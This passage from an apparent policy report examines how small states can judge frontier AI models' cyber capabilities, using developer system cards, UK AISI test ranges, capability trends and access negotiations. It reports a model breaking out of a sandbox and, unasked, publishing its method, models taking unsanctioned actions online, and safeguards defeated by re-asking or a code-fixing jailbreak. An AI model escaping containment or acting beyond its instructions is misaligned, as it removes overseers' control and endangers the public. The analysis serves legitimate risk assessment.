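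The simulated networks in these tests lacked many of the defensive tools that real ones have, so the results may overstate the danger to a well-run hospital. But the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so a patient attacker might get further. Anthropic's test of exploit writing on Firefox left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, both since patched. When Anthropic removed those two, the model still did better than its predecessors. This suggests a real gain in skill, but it is not evidence that the model can take over an up-to-date browser at will.

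Some tests were no longer informative. The model solved all 35 puzzles that Anthropic used from Cybench, a public set, so the results don't show whether it could have solved harder ones. The company admits that it therefore relies increasingly on subjective judgement. Late in its evaluation, it also found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities, and it isn't confident that it has found all such problems.

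Anthropic's own staff do most of the checking. Its specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on what the results mean for catastrophic risk. Outside groups also test the model, but the company summarises their work, and the cyber chapter does not name them. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary of findings by one outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of the group's report, and removed a quotation that had come from a different model. Anthropic also corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after releasing it in June. These errors were minor and the company listed them openly, but they show that an agency should record which version it read.

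A company that wants to sell a model has reason to play down its dangers, but one that withholds a model can gain from a frightening description, which also advertises how advanced its technology is. Schneier called Project Glasswing a fantastic PR move. Competitors, regulators and future customers also read the card, so a false claim that outsiders can disprove can harm the company.

A developer's embarrassing admissions therefore deserve more trust than its favourable claims. The card reports that an early version of the model broke out of a sandbox when a tester asked it to and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on public websites. Anthropic had little to gain from inventing that. Failures that outside testers report deserve similar trust and are easier for another institute to check.

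A small agency can do some checking of its own without access to the model. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each of their published hashes with the document it was computed from within 135 days of reporting the flaw. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, that deadline fell on 20 August 2026. An analyst who saved the April page can compare the documents with the hashes.

### Ireland's National Cyber Risk Assessment

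The Irish NCSC could also assess the new model against its National Cyber Risk Assessment, which it had published on 2 December 2025, according to Matheson's *New National Cyber Risk Assessment and SME Cyber Resilience Report Published*. The risk assessment covers risks to the whole country from any source, including accidents.

The method dates from the first assessment in 2022, when officials identified the functions on which the State depends and the organisations that perform them, rated how critical each one was, and looked for failures that could spread from one sector to another. For the 2025 edition, the agency kept the 2022 data as a baseline. It reviewed Irish incidents and threats abroad, wrote "reasonable worst-case" scenarios, and revised its ratings after consulting the authorities responsible for each sector.

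Each rating covers a scenario's likelihood and its impact. The likelihood terms stand for percentage ranges, so "real possibility" means a 36–55% chance that the scenario occurs and "highly likely" means 76–90%. Impact has a similar scale, from low to significant. The agency describes its approach as qualitative, so the percentages express officials' judgement rather than a calculation from data.

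The health sector's likelihood rating stayed at "real possibility", but its impact rating rose from moderate to significant because hospitals depend more on digital records. The likelihood rating for water rose from "unlikely" to "real possibility". In November 2023, attackers had broken into Israeli-made control equipment at a private water scheme in the west of Ireland, leaving up to 160 households without water for as long as two days. They chose the equipment because it was made in Israel, and probably had no interest in Ireland. A frontier model could make such attacks more common, because an exploit for one product works wherever it is installed.

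The assessment's warnings about AI mostly concern convincing phishing messages, deepfakes and attacks on AI installed in Irish infrastructure. Its examples include fake Brazilian government websites built with AI tools and North Korean workers who used AI to get remote jobs under false names. None of the examples involves a model that finds vulnerabilities or writes exploits by itself.

In one forecast that comes closer, the agency considered it a "realistic possibility" that a growing divide between organisations that keep pace with AI and those that cannot would significantly affect the vulnerability of critical systems by 2027. The judgement appears to come from a British report in the bibliography. It fits fairly well with the case of a hospital that cannot install patches fast enough. But it had no visible effect on the ratings, since none of the published reasons for changing a sector's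 likelihood or impact mentions AI.

In April 2026 the government could use the assessment to see which sectors mattered most and how failures might spread between them, but it was little help in judging how much a new model had changed the likelihood of an attack.

### How quickly an assessment goes out of date

New Zealand's NCSC developed its advice in stages over a few months. NCSC's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) appeared on 23 April, 16 days after the announcement, with advice for senior leaders and network defenders. Unlike the Irish statement, it warned that attackers can exploit newly found vulnerabilities faster and at larger scale. NCSC's *Frontier AI* (2026) followed on 18 June with guidance on managing the growing number of vulnerabilities. Later, NCSC's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, part of the agency's quarterly reporting, named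 Mythos Preview and recommended that defenders use AI to check their own code. These documents give general advice and do not measure the threat to New Zealand.

Norway, Estonia and Singapore each publish an annual national report on cyber threats. The Norwegian and Estonian reports usually come out in the first months of the year. An edition on that schedule would have gone to print before anyone outside Anthropic and its testers knew about Mythos Preview, and the next would appear almost a year after the April announcement. Singapore's report usually comes out in the middle of the year or later, which would have suited the announcement better, but only by chance, because developers do not time their releases to fit national reports.

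According to an estimate based on UK AISI's tests, the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that trend continued for the *t* months between two editions of a document, the length would grow by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/4.7.

| Time between assessments | Growth if capability doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|
| Three weeks, as between Australia's notices of April 2026 | 1.1-fold |
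| Three months | 1.6-fold |
| One year | 5.9-fold |
| Three years, as between Ireland's two assessments | about 200-fold |

At the assumed rate, models would go from completing tasks that take a skilled person one hour to completing tasks that take almost six hours within a year. The result depends heavily on that rate. Task length would grow by a factor of 2.8 in a year if the doubling time were eight months, and by a factor of 16 if it were three months. Even a small error in the rate compounds over three years, so the last row mainly shows that nobody should extrapolate that far.

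The 5.9-fold increase in the length of tasks that models can complete is calculated from a trend. It does not measure national risk, and attacks on a country need not increase by the same factor. If a criminal group could already break into a hospital's old server with last year's model, a better model adds little to the danger for that hospital. If the hospital has since replaced the server, the danger may even have fallen. The figure indicates how outdated a description of the models' abilities may be after a year, but a government would still have to work out what the change means for its own systems.

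An agency that relies on a developer's published documents starts its assessment well after the developer does, even if it reacts at once. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the public learned of it.

More frequent national assessments would be expensive and mostly unnecessary. The facts that take longest to collect, such as which hospitals share a supplier or which water schemes use the same controller, change slowly enough that assessing them every two or three years is sufficient. But what models can do and who can use them can change in weeks. An agency could cover model capabilities and access in a separate note of a few pages, and revise it every quarter and whenever a developer announces a large improvement in capability or opens a restricted model to more users.

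Australia's example shows that agencies can revise guidance quickly. ASD published its first notice two days after the announcement of Mythos Preview and replaced it with fuller advice three weeks later, explaining that it had become clearer what such models could and could not do. ASD has far more staff than the Irish NCSC, but such an update depends mainly on someone having the duty to write it. The Irish agency promised to update its guidance as the situation evolved, and it qualified its claims about attackers and defenders with "at this time" and "at present". A review date would have been more useful to a hospital manager who finds the statement in December and needs to know which parts still apply.

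## Tests and warnings borrowed from larger states

A foreign government institute has less reason than a developer to praise or advertise a model, and anyone can read what it publishes. UK AISI released its results on Mythos Preview within six days of the announcement, and the British government sent business leaders an open letter two days later, as Farrell recounts. The results were therefore out by 13 April, the day Ireland's NCSC issued its own statement. Small states can also borrow official warnings, which are easier to act on than test results but usually harder to check.

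### The simulated company network

UK AISI's best-known test of attacking skill is a cyber range called "The Last Ones". It imitates a company network of about 20 computers in four separate sections. Experts have arranged flaws in it so that an attacker can get from one end to the other. The model starts with access to the network, as if someone had opened a malicious attachment, and tries to steal data from a protected internal database. To do this, it has to map the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move between machines and take unfamiliar programs apart to see how they work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones. The model has the usual hacking tools and a simple program that lets it run a command, read the result and choose the next command. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

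An attempt counts as a success only if the model completes all 32 steps within 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. UK AISI also records how far each failed attempt got.

The test network has no defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off alarms elsewhere. Its designers also built in a path to the database, which a real network may not have. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, and that it could not say for sure how the model would perform against well-defended ones.

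The missing defenders matter a great deal to a hospital because defenders can limit how often an attacker tries. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of attempts and its user can start again after each failure. The chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If staff notice the first failed attempt and shut the attacker out, the chance stays at 30%.

Other testers have begun to examine defended targets, with mixed results. The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its report, found that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model's evasion score was 52%, compared with 51% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. However, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, reports that frontier systems could alter their attack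 code to get past the defences on individual machines. An Irish agency could reasonably conclude that good defences still help, but it has no figure for how much.

### How much ten attempts can show

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 successes in 10 attempts for a later version of Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

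Later figures come from a joint test with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which CAISI (2026) published in July and updated on 12 August. The institutes tested Kimi K3, a model whose Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish its parameters by the end of July. Kimi K3 completed the range in one of ten attempts. By then four publicly released closed models had also completed it. The most capable, which the institutes did not name, had done so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

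| Model | Reported | Completed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Kimi K3 | August 2026 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Best closed model, unnamed | August 2026 | 7 of 10 | 40–89% |

The last column shows how little ten attempts establish. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate well above or below 30%, just as a fair coin can land heads 3 times in 10. A Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For *n* attempts and an observed rate *p*, its two ends are

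[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 3 successes in 10 this comes to (0.492 ± 0.343)/1.384, or about 11% to 60%.

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap widely, but that doesn't rule out a real difference, so it is better to compare the versions directly. Together they succeeded in nine of twenty attempts. If they were equally good, the newer one would get six or more of those nine successes by chance about 18% of the time, which is too often to conclude from these results that the model improved. A tester would need around 42 attempts with each version to distinguish a true success rate of 30% from one of 60% with reasonable confidence.

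Other evidence still makes an improvement likely. Another UK AISI range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the network's ordinary office section, so its failure did not show whether it could attack industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. UK AISI concluded that abilities can jump without a new product release. An agency that records a result only under the name "Mythos Preview" may therefore be relying on a test of an older version than the one in use.

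Published counts can also change. UK AISI's initial report gave GPT-5.5 2 successes in 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, while the May post gives 3. The difference is not statistically meaningful, but a minister's briefing that quotes the older number will look wrong to anyone who checks.

An analyst in Dublin can redo all of this arithmetic without access to any model, but must trust that the developer supplied the version it said it did, that UK AISI ran the attempts as described, and that 20 hours is a fair estimate of the human effort. The intervals don't account for uncertainty about any of these, or for the difference between the range and an Irish network.

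### The doubling time and its limits

UK AISI's trend estimate comes from a separate set of narrower tasks, each of which tests a skill such as breaking into a website or taking a program apart. The institute timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates of the time needed for the rest. It uses these times and each model's success rates to work out the length of task the model would complete 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date.

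In November 2025 this method gave a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026 the estimate for the period since late 2024 had fallen to 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. UK AISI does not know whether they mark a new, faster trend.

The main difficulty is that the tasks have become too easy. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so they can't be used to find where it would start to fail. UK AISI keeps the results comparable by limiting models to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the limit on the range, so the results understate what a patient attacker could do. They closely agree with those of METR, a research non-profit whose software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. This supports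 the general direction, but software engineering is a broader skill than attacking computers.

The trend does not show when a model will be able to break into a particular kind of network, and UK AISI explicitly does not give a date.

### The lag between closed and open-weight models

A state that doesn't control access to frontier models benefits when developers restrict them, but only until someone publishes the parameters of a model that can do the same things. Once a model's parameters are public, its developer can no longer monitor or ban users. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

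The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on the narrow tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November on the range. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, but on the range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier for cyber tasks. It was therefore more than seven months behind in carrying out a long attack. UK AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also made no special effort to maximise the open-weight models' performance, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

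Four to seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview is early August to early November 2026. UK AISI warned against this extrapolation because open-weight developers might not match the unusually large jump in April. The test of Kimi K3 partly supports that warning. In August the model completed the range in 1 of 10 attempts, which is statistically hard to distinguish from Mythos Preview's original 3, but it averaged only 17 steps. In a test of exploit writing on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web page code in the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, whereas the most capable models did so for 20 flaws on average. Exploit writing was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting Mythos Preview, so this evidence suggests the restriction still had some value four months later.

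Even seven months is short for a public body. Ireland's law on the security of essential services is more than two years behind the EU's deadline. In seven months a hospital can make offline backups and isolate its oldest servers, but it probably can't replace those servers. It also has less than the full seven months, because it can't use the restricted model and has to wait for vendors to find and fix the flaws.

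Hostile states already use open models. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the British agency has observed Russian hackers adapting and retraining such models for intelligence work. Refusals barely slow such users down. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, UK AISI got round the refusal by asking again a few times.

One company's restrictions also do little if a competitor sells a similar model. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, May 2026) pointed out that OpenAI's model was generally available. This gives users less access than open weights would, because OpenAI can still block requests and close accounts. The institutes switched off the US models' safeguards for the comparison with Kimi K3, so the results show what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer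 can get from them.

A small state can at least test open-weight models without asking anyone. The exploit-writing test, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, and *AgentCyberRange* is an open set of simulated networks. UK AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt on its own range would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Opus 4.6. Ten attempts with each of the two open models would cost less than $500. An Irish university could run such tests every few months to track how open-weight models progress, but it would still need foreign results for closed models to compare them with.

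### Sharing results between governments

The international network of AI safety institutes lets government testers work together. Among the five small states, only Singapore joined with its own institute. For a state without testers, the published results are probably more useful than membership. Norway, which was outside the network when the network launched, had the same access as Singapore to the British and American assessment of Kimi K3.

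The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts, reviews research and can save a small ministry months of reading. But its 2026 edition came out in February, two months before Mythos Preview was announced, so it could not help anyone assess that model.

Most sharing is less formal. One agency reads another's findings and restates them in its own words, and the claims tend to grow stronger. WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, a summary of Britain's April letter, gives the doubling time as four months and applies it to "frontier model capabilities". UK AISI's figure was 4.7 months, for the length of certain cyber tasks under a token limit. Over a year, the shorter doubling time means an eightfold increase instead of a roughly sixfold one. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, went further in a joint statement with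 the Bank of England and the Treasury. They said that current models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve, and left out UK AISI's reservations about undefended networks.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) was more careful. Its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 15 April, opens by describing models that can "reportedly" cut the time needed to find flaws and write exploits from months to hours. "Reportedly" indicates that CSA had not measured this itself. Eight days later, New Zealand's NCSC wrote that such models "have demonstrated" the ability to find vulnerabilities, which was accurate but left unclear who had seen the demonstration.

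### What the British agency said between April and November

On 22 April Richard Horne, who heads the United Kingdom's NCSC, told Sky News that models such as Mythos were "warning shots". *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* (Manthorpe, 2026) reports that he did not consider AI a national security threat at present, because the new models were exposing more vulnerabilities rather than finding new kinds of attack. He still wanted organisations to act with ten times the urgency.

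His reason only weakly supports the conclusion. The likelihood of an attack depends on how many usable flaws attackers can find, whether or not the technique is new. A small state could accept Horne's description of the technology, which agreed with the published tests, and still reach its own view of the threat. His remark was also about the United Kingdom, whose defences and enemies differ from Ireland's.

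In August the British NCSC responded to incidents in which AI models under evaluation had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight, and warned that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough. His warning was about the conduct of the models and the companies testing them. It adds a danger to Horne's April assessment, which was about people using models as tools, but does not correct that assessment.

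By 3 November the agency had also changed its assessment of the original danger. In its annual report, it told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. The agency thought it highly likely that ransomware with AI-powered malware would hit such infrastructure by 2028, and Horne named China as the state best placed to use AI in this way. He still maintained that AI had not invented new ways to attack, but attackers could now find and exploit old weaknesses on a scale "once unimaginable".

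An outsider can check the claim about scale against published tests and the number of patches. The claim about China's intentions is based on intelligence that the British agency won't publish, and Ireland has little of its own to compare it with. Ireland can still ask its British counterparts how confident they are and whether their sources cover attacks on other countries. An agency could record the two-year forecast now and, once the outcome is known, use its accuracy to decide how far to trust the next one.

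### The American encryption warning of December 2026

A warning at the start of December was much harder to check. Most secure communication relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful time. A large quantum computer, if someone builds one, could solve the problems behind the most common methods. Post-quantum cryptography uses problems that quantum computers should also be unable to solve.

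On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. On the same day the NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that recent AI advances did not pose an immediate and widespread threat to current cryptography, although they too called for faster upgrades. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* distinguishes between the two statements, but The Journal, an Irish news site, attributed the call for immediate acceleration to the joint one. Its readers could easily have concluded that the US government was giving every organisation the advice it gave to operators of military and intelligence systems.

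The agencies did not disclose what had alarmed them. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that US developers had found something that affects some of the cryptography now in use, and that the agencies assessed it with the companies. The joint statement does not name the affected systems, so a bank in Dublin cannot tell whether it uses one of them. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other companies backed the call for stronger protection. Their support shows that several informed parties agree, but some of them may have made the discoveries or learned of them from the same briefing.

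Two days before the warning, Anthropic had published a separate result that outsiders could examine. An unreleased Claude model had found a new theoretical approach to some of the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Cryptographers who assessed the work explain in The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* that an attack would need computing resources far beyond what is realistic. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said the approach does not improve on known attacks against the standards themselves. Daniele Micciancio of UC San Diego advised against stopping the migration to post-quantum standards, because a quantum computer could break the older methods much more easily. A small state with one or two good cryptographers could follow this argument and form its own opinion, but even Ireland's best cryptographer could not examine the undisclosed discoveries.

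Matthew Prince, head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said that the company had received a briefing and would bring its own deadline forward from 2029 to 2027. Moving a large project forward by two years costs money, so this is better evidence than a statement of support. However, in The Journal's *'No need to panic' (just yet) over unusual warning from AI companies* (2026), Brian Honan said that Prince had "probably jumped the gun" with an alarming first post, which Prince then softened. Honan advised people to follow the measured guidance from government agencies.

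A small state can make much of the decision about when to replace its encryption without knowing what the NSA has secretly learned. Attackers can copy encrypted data today and keep it until they can read it. If a record must stay confidential for *s* years and the move to new encryption takes *m* years, the last records sent under the old system are at risk if anyone breaks it within *m* + *s* years. For a hospital whose patient files must stay private for 30 years and whose migration takes four, that period is 34 years, so it should start now whatever the NSA has learned. With the same migration time, a password that expires after a day is at risk only if the break comes within about four years, so an undisclosed discovery could change the priority of replacing the encryption that protects it.

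European authorities mostly told organisations to keep to plans they already had. ADS Advance's *UK urged to take AI cyber threats seriously* (2026) reports that Horne had spoken about preparing for post-quantum encryption at a conference in April. The British NCSC reported that on 3 December he advised organisations with valuable data or critical systems to complete their most urgent work by 1 January 2031, and recommended a measured approach for most others. Portugal's cyber agency issued national advice the next day. ECO's *Após sobressalto, Centro de Cibersegurança explica como manter dados seguros* (2026) says the agency recommended that organisations find out where they use encryption, assess the risks and decide what to replace first, with the most sensitive data protected by the end of 2030. It also recommended moving as soon as possible to version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that secures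 connections to websites. The upgrade makes post-quantum encryption possible but does not switch it on.

In Ireland, the MEP Barry Andrews called on banks and other critical infrastructure to upgrade as soon as possible, while reminding people that AI companies have a profit motive. He also pointed to the EU's roadmap, under which member states should begin the transition to post-quantum encryption by the end of 2026 and critical infrastructure should complete it no later than 2030, according to Mondaq's *Preparing For Post-quantum Encryption*. When the American warning came, Ireland had four weeks left to meet the first deadline.

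## Negotiating direct access to a foreign company's model

UK AISI and its American counterpart choose which questions their published tests address. If Ireland's NCSC wants to know whether a closed model can break into the software Irish hospitals use, it has to ask the developer for access. The EU and the United Kingdom both sought access to Anthropic's models during 2026, and both found that the US government had a say in the outcome.

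### From a briefing to the model itself

A briefing is the least a developer can offer an agency. The developer's staff explain how the model works and answer questions that the published documents leave open, such as which software versions a test used. Germany's BSI got about this much in April, when talks with Anthropic gave it insight into how Mythos Preview worked but no chance to test it, as The Decoder reported. An agency can't check what it hears in a briefing, but it can ask about its own concerns, which a system card doesn't allow.

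An agency with an account on the company's interface can set its own tasks, repeat them and count the failures. The model still runs on the company's computers, with the company's safeguards in place. If it declines to write an exploit, the tester learns that the safeguard worked on that request, but not whether the model could have written the exploit. The company may also keep what the tester types. Anthropic required customer data to be kept for 30 days for Fable 5, the related model it sold to the public, so that it could study attempts to get round the safeguards. An agency that used Fable to search a hospital's code for flaws would leave a record of those flaws with a foreign company.

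To measure what a model can do, a tester needs a version with the safeguards switched off or reduced. Results from such a version indicate what a criminal could do after stealing the model or defeating its safeguards. UK AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, receives these versions and can test in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations by the time of the article, some of them on unreleased models.

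Testers also need the version that customers get, to measure how hard its safeguards are to defeat. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and several private groups spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks, but the company thinks someone will probably find one eventually.

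The fullest form of access is to the model's parameters. A tester who has them can record the model's internal calculations while it works, retrain it to stop refusing, and look for signs that it performs worse on purpose during tests. The tester can also confirm that two tests used the same version, whereas a tester who only has an interface must rely on the developer's word. Anyone can do all this with an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model would be giving away its most valuable asset, and none of the reports on European testing in 2026 describes such an arrangement.

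More access helps an agency only if it has staff who can use it. An agency without testers would probably learn more from an afternoon with the developer's engineers than from a version of the model without safeguards.

### POLITICO's inquiry in April

In the week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, POLITICO spoke to officials from eight national cyber agencies in Europe. Only the BSI confirmed it was in talks with Anthropic. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, declined to say whether it was in contact with the company. The European Commission's AI Office spoke regularly with Anthropic under a voluntary code of practice, but did not say whether those talks covered Mythos.

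The inquiry gives only a minimum number of agencies in talks with a company, because an agency that declines to comment may also be in talks. The Decoder's summary of the results does not name the other seven agencies, so they cannot be treated as evidence about Ireland or Estonia in particular.

The Decoder attributes the gap between Britain and the EU to the EU's lack of a counterpart able to work with the developers at the same technical level. UK AISI had tested at least 16 models, three of them before their public launch. It had hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it can pay more than standard rates. The AI Office had more than 125 staff but had lost candidates because of its rigid pay scales and months-long hiring process. Hostility to European regulation was a less likely explanation, since Anthropic had signed the EU's code.

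This explanation fits the events of April well but those of September less well, because UK AISI lost access to a new model in September even though nobody had suggested that its staff had become less skilled.

### ENISA's five months of waiting

Political pressure on Anthropic and the Commission grew in May. Thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission, asking that ENISA get access to the new generation of models, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. The Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing the short notice.

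In late May, Anthropic offered ENISA access to one of its models. Brandstätter (2026) reported on 1 June, in *EU cybersecurity agency set to get access to Anthropic’s AI model*, that the offer was for a forthcoming Mythos model and followed weeks of discussions with the Commission. The two sides then spent months arguing over the type and scope of access, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

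On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic, through an export control directive, to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To make sure it complied, the company disabled both models for all customers.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. By Anthropic's account, officials believed that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other models on sale could find them too. It had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government did not publish its evidence. However, the order was poorly matched to the concern as Anthropic described it. A jailbreak works for anyone who knows it,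 regardless of nationality, and an order against foreigners shuts out allied testers but does not stop American criminals from trying it.

Some of the roughly 200 organisations with Mythos Preview could continue to use it because the directive named only the two newest models. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos among them and describes ENISA as cut off. The Commission announced ENISA's access only in September, so the agency had probably lost the prospect of access rather than a working account.

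The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Its letter said that the company no longer needed a licence to export either model, including for "deemed exports", in which a foreign national receives controlled technology inside the United States, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) reported that this followed Anthropic's agreement to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more with the government.

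ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reports that Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide from 1 July, but that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations while Anthropic discussed wider access with the US government. The end of the legal ban made it possible again for ENISA to get access, but did not itself grant that access.

On 10 September, 156 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. If UK AISI's estimated trend held, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models can complete had about doubled in those 156 days. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 nine days before Regnier's statement, and ENISA would not get it. Regnier did not say whether ENISA could switch off any safeguards, so outsiders don't know what its tests can show.

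OpenAI moved much faster, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after launching it on 3 September. ENISA made the request in both cases, so the long wait for Mythos probably had more to do with Anthropic and the US government than with any weakness of the agency. But the cases differed in important ways, because no export order had interrupted the talks with OpenAI, and since 2 August the Commission had been able to enforce the EU's rules on the most capable models. Clubic notes that the Commission did not say whether political pressure had made a difference.

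### The American executive order on early access

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June, ten days before the export directive. The order gave officials until 1 August to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the US government early access to their most capable models. A classified benchmarking process would determine which models the framework covered, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Foreign officials therefore have no public test for predicting whether it will cover a model.

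Accounts differ on when an allied institute could test a model. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes access for up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners", which would mean that even a trusted partner has to wait for up to a month. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) describes the 30 days as coming before a broader release, which would mean that an allied institute could test a model alongside the Americans. The law firm quotes the order's wording and is probably the better guide.

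Developers who give early access receive confidentiality and intellectual property protections, which make them more willing to take part but could also prevent an American tester from telling the Irish government what it found. When CAISI and UK AISI published their results on the Chinese model Kimi K3, they did not name the best American model they had compared it with.

Commentators disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the order encourages access without requiring it and expressly rejects mandatory licensing. But on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would initially provide GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. The company did not think such a process should become the long-term default, according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026).

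In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies and other bodies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approved private companies' releases, as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. The think tank often criticises the administration, but its description seems closer to the companies' experience than the order's wording does, because a developer that had just lost two products to an export directive had good reason to agree to the next request.

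The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, so a small state negotiating with an American company that autumn could not look up whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner (2026) was still asking that question in mid-October, in *The Many Open Questions*.

### How UK AISI lost access and regained it

UK AISI had tested Mythos Preview within a week of its announcement and helped to test Fable 5 before launch. It had the best claim of any foreign institute to the next model, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Henry de Zoete, its director, told a House of Commons committee that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United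 States had the model at its release. ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026) cites a government source, quoted by the Financial Times, who said British security officials feared that this might be a sign of things to come.

Later in September, POLITICO reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said this had been the policy with every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month, which is consistent with the official's account if the American testers finished early enough to leave time for the British.

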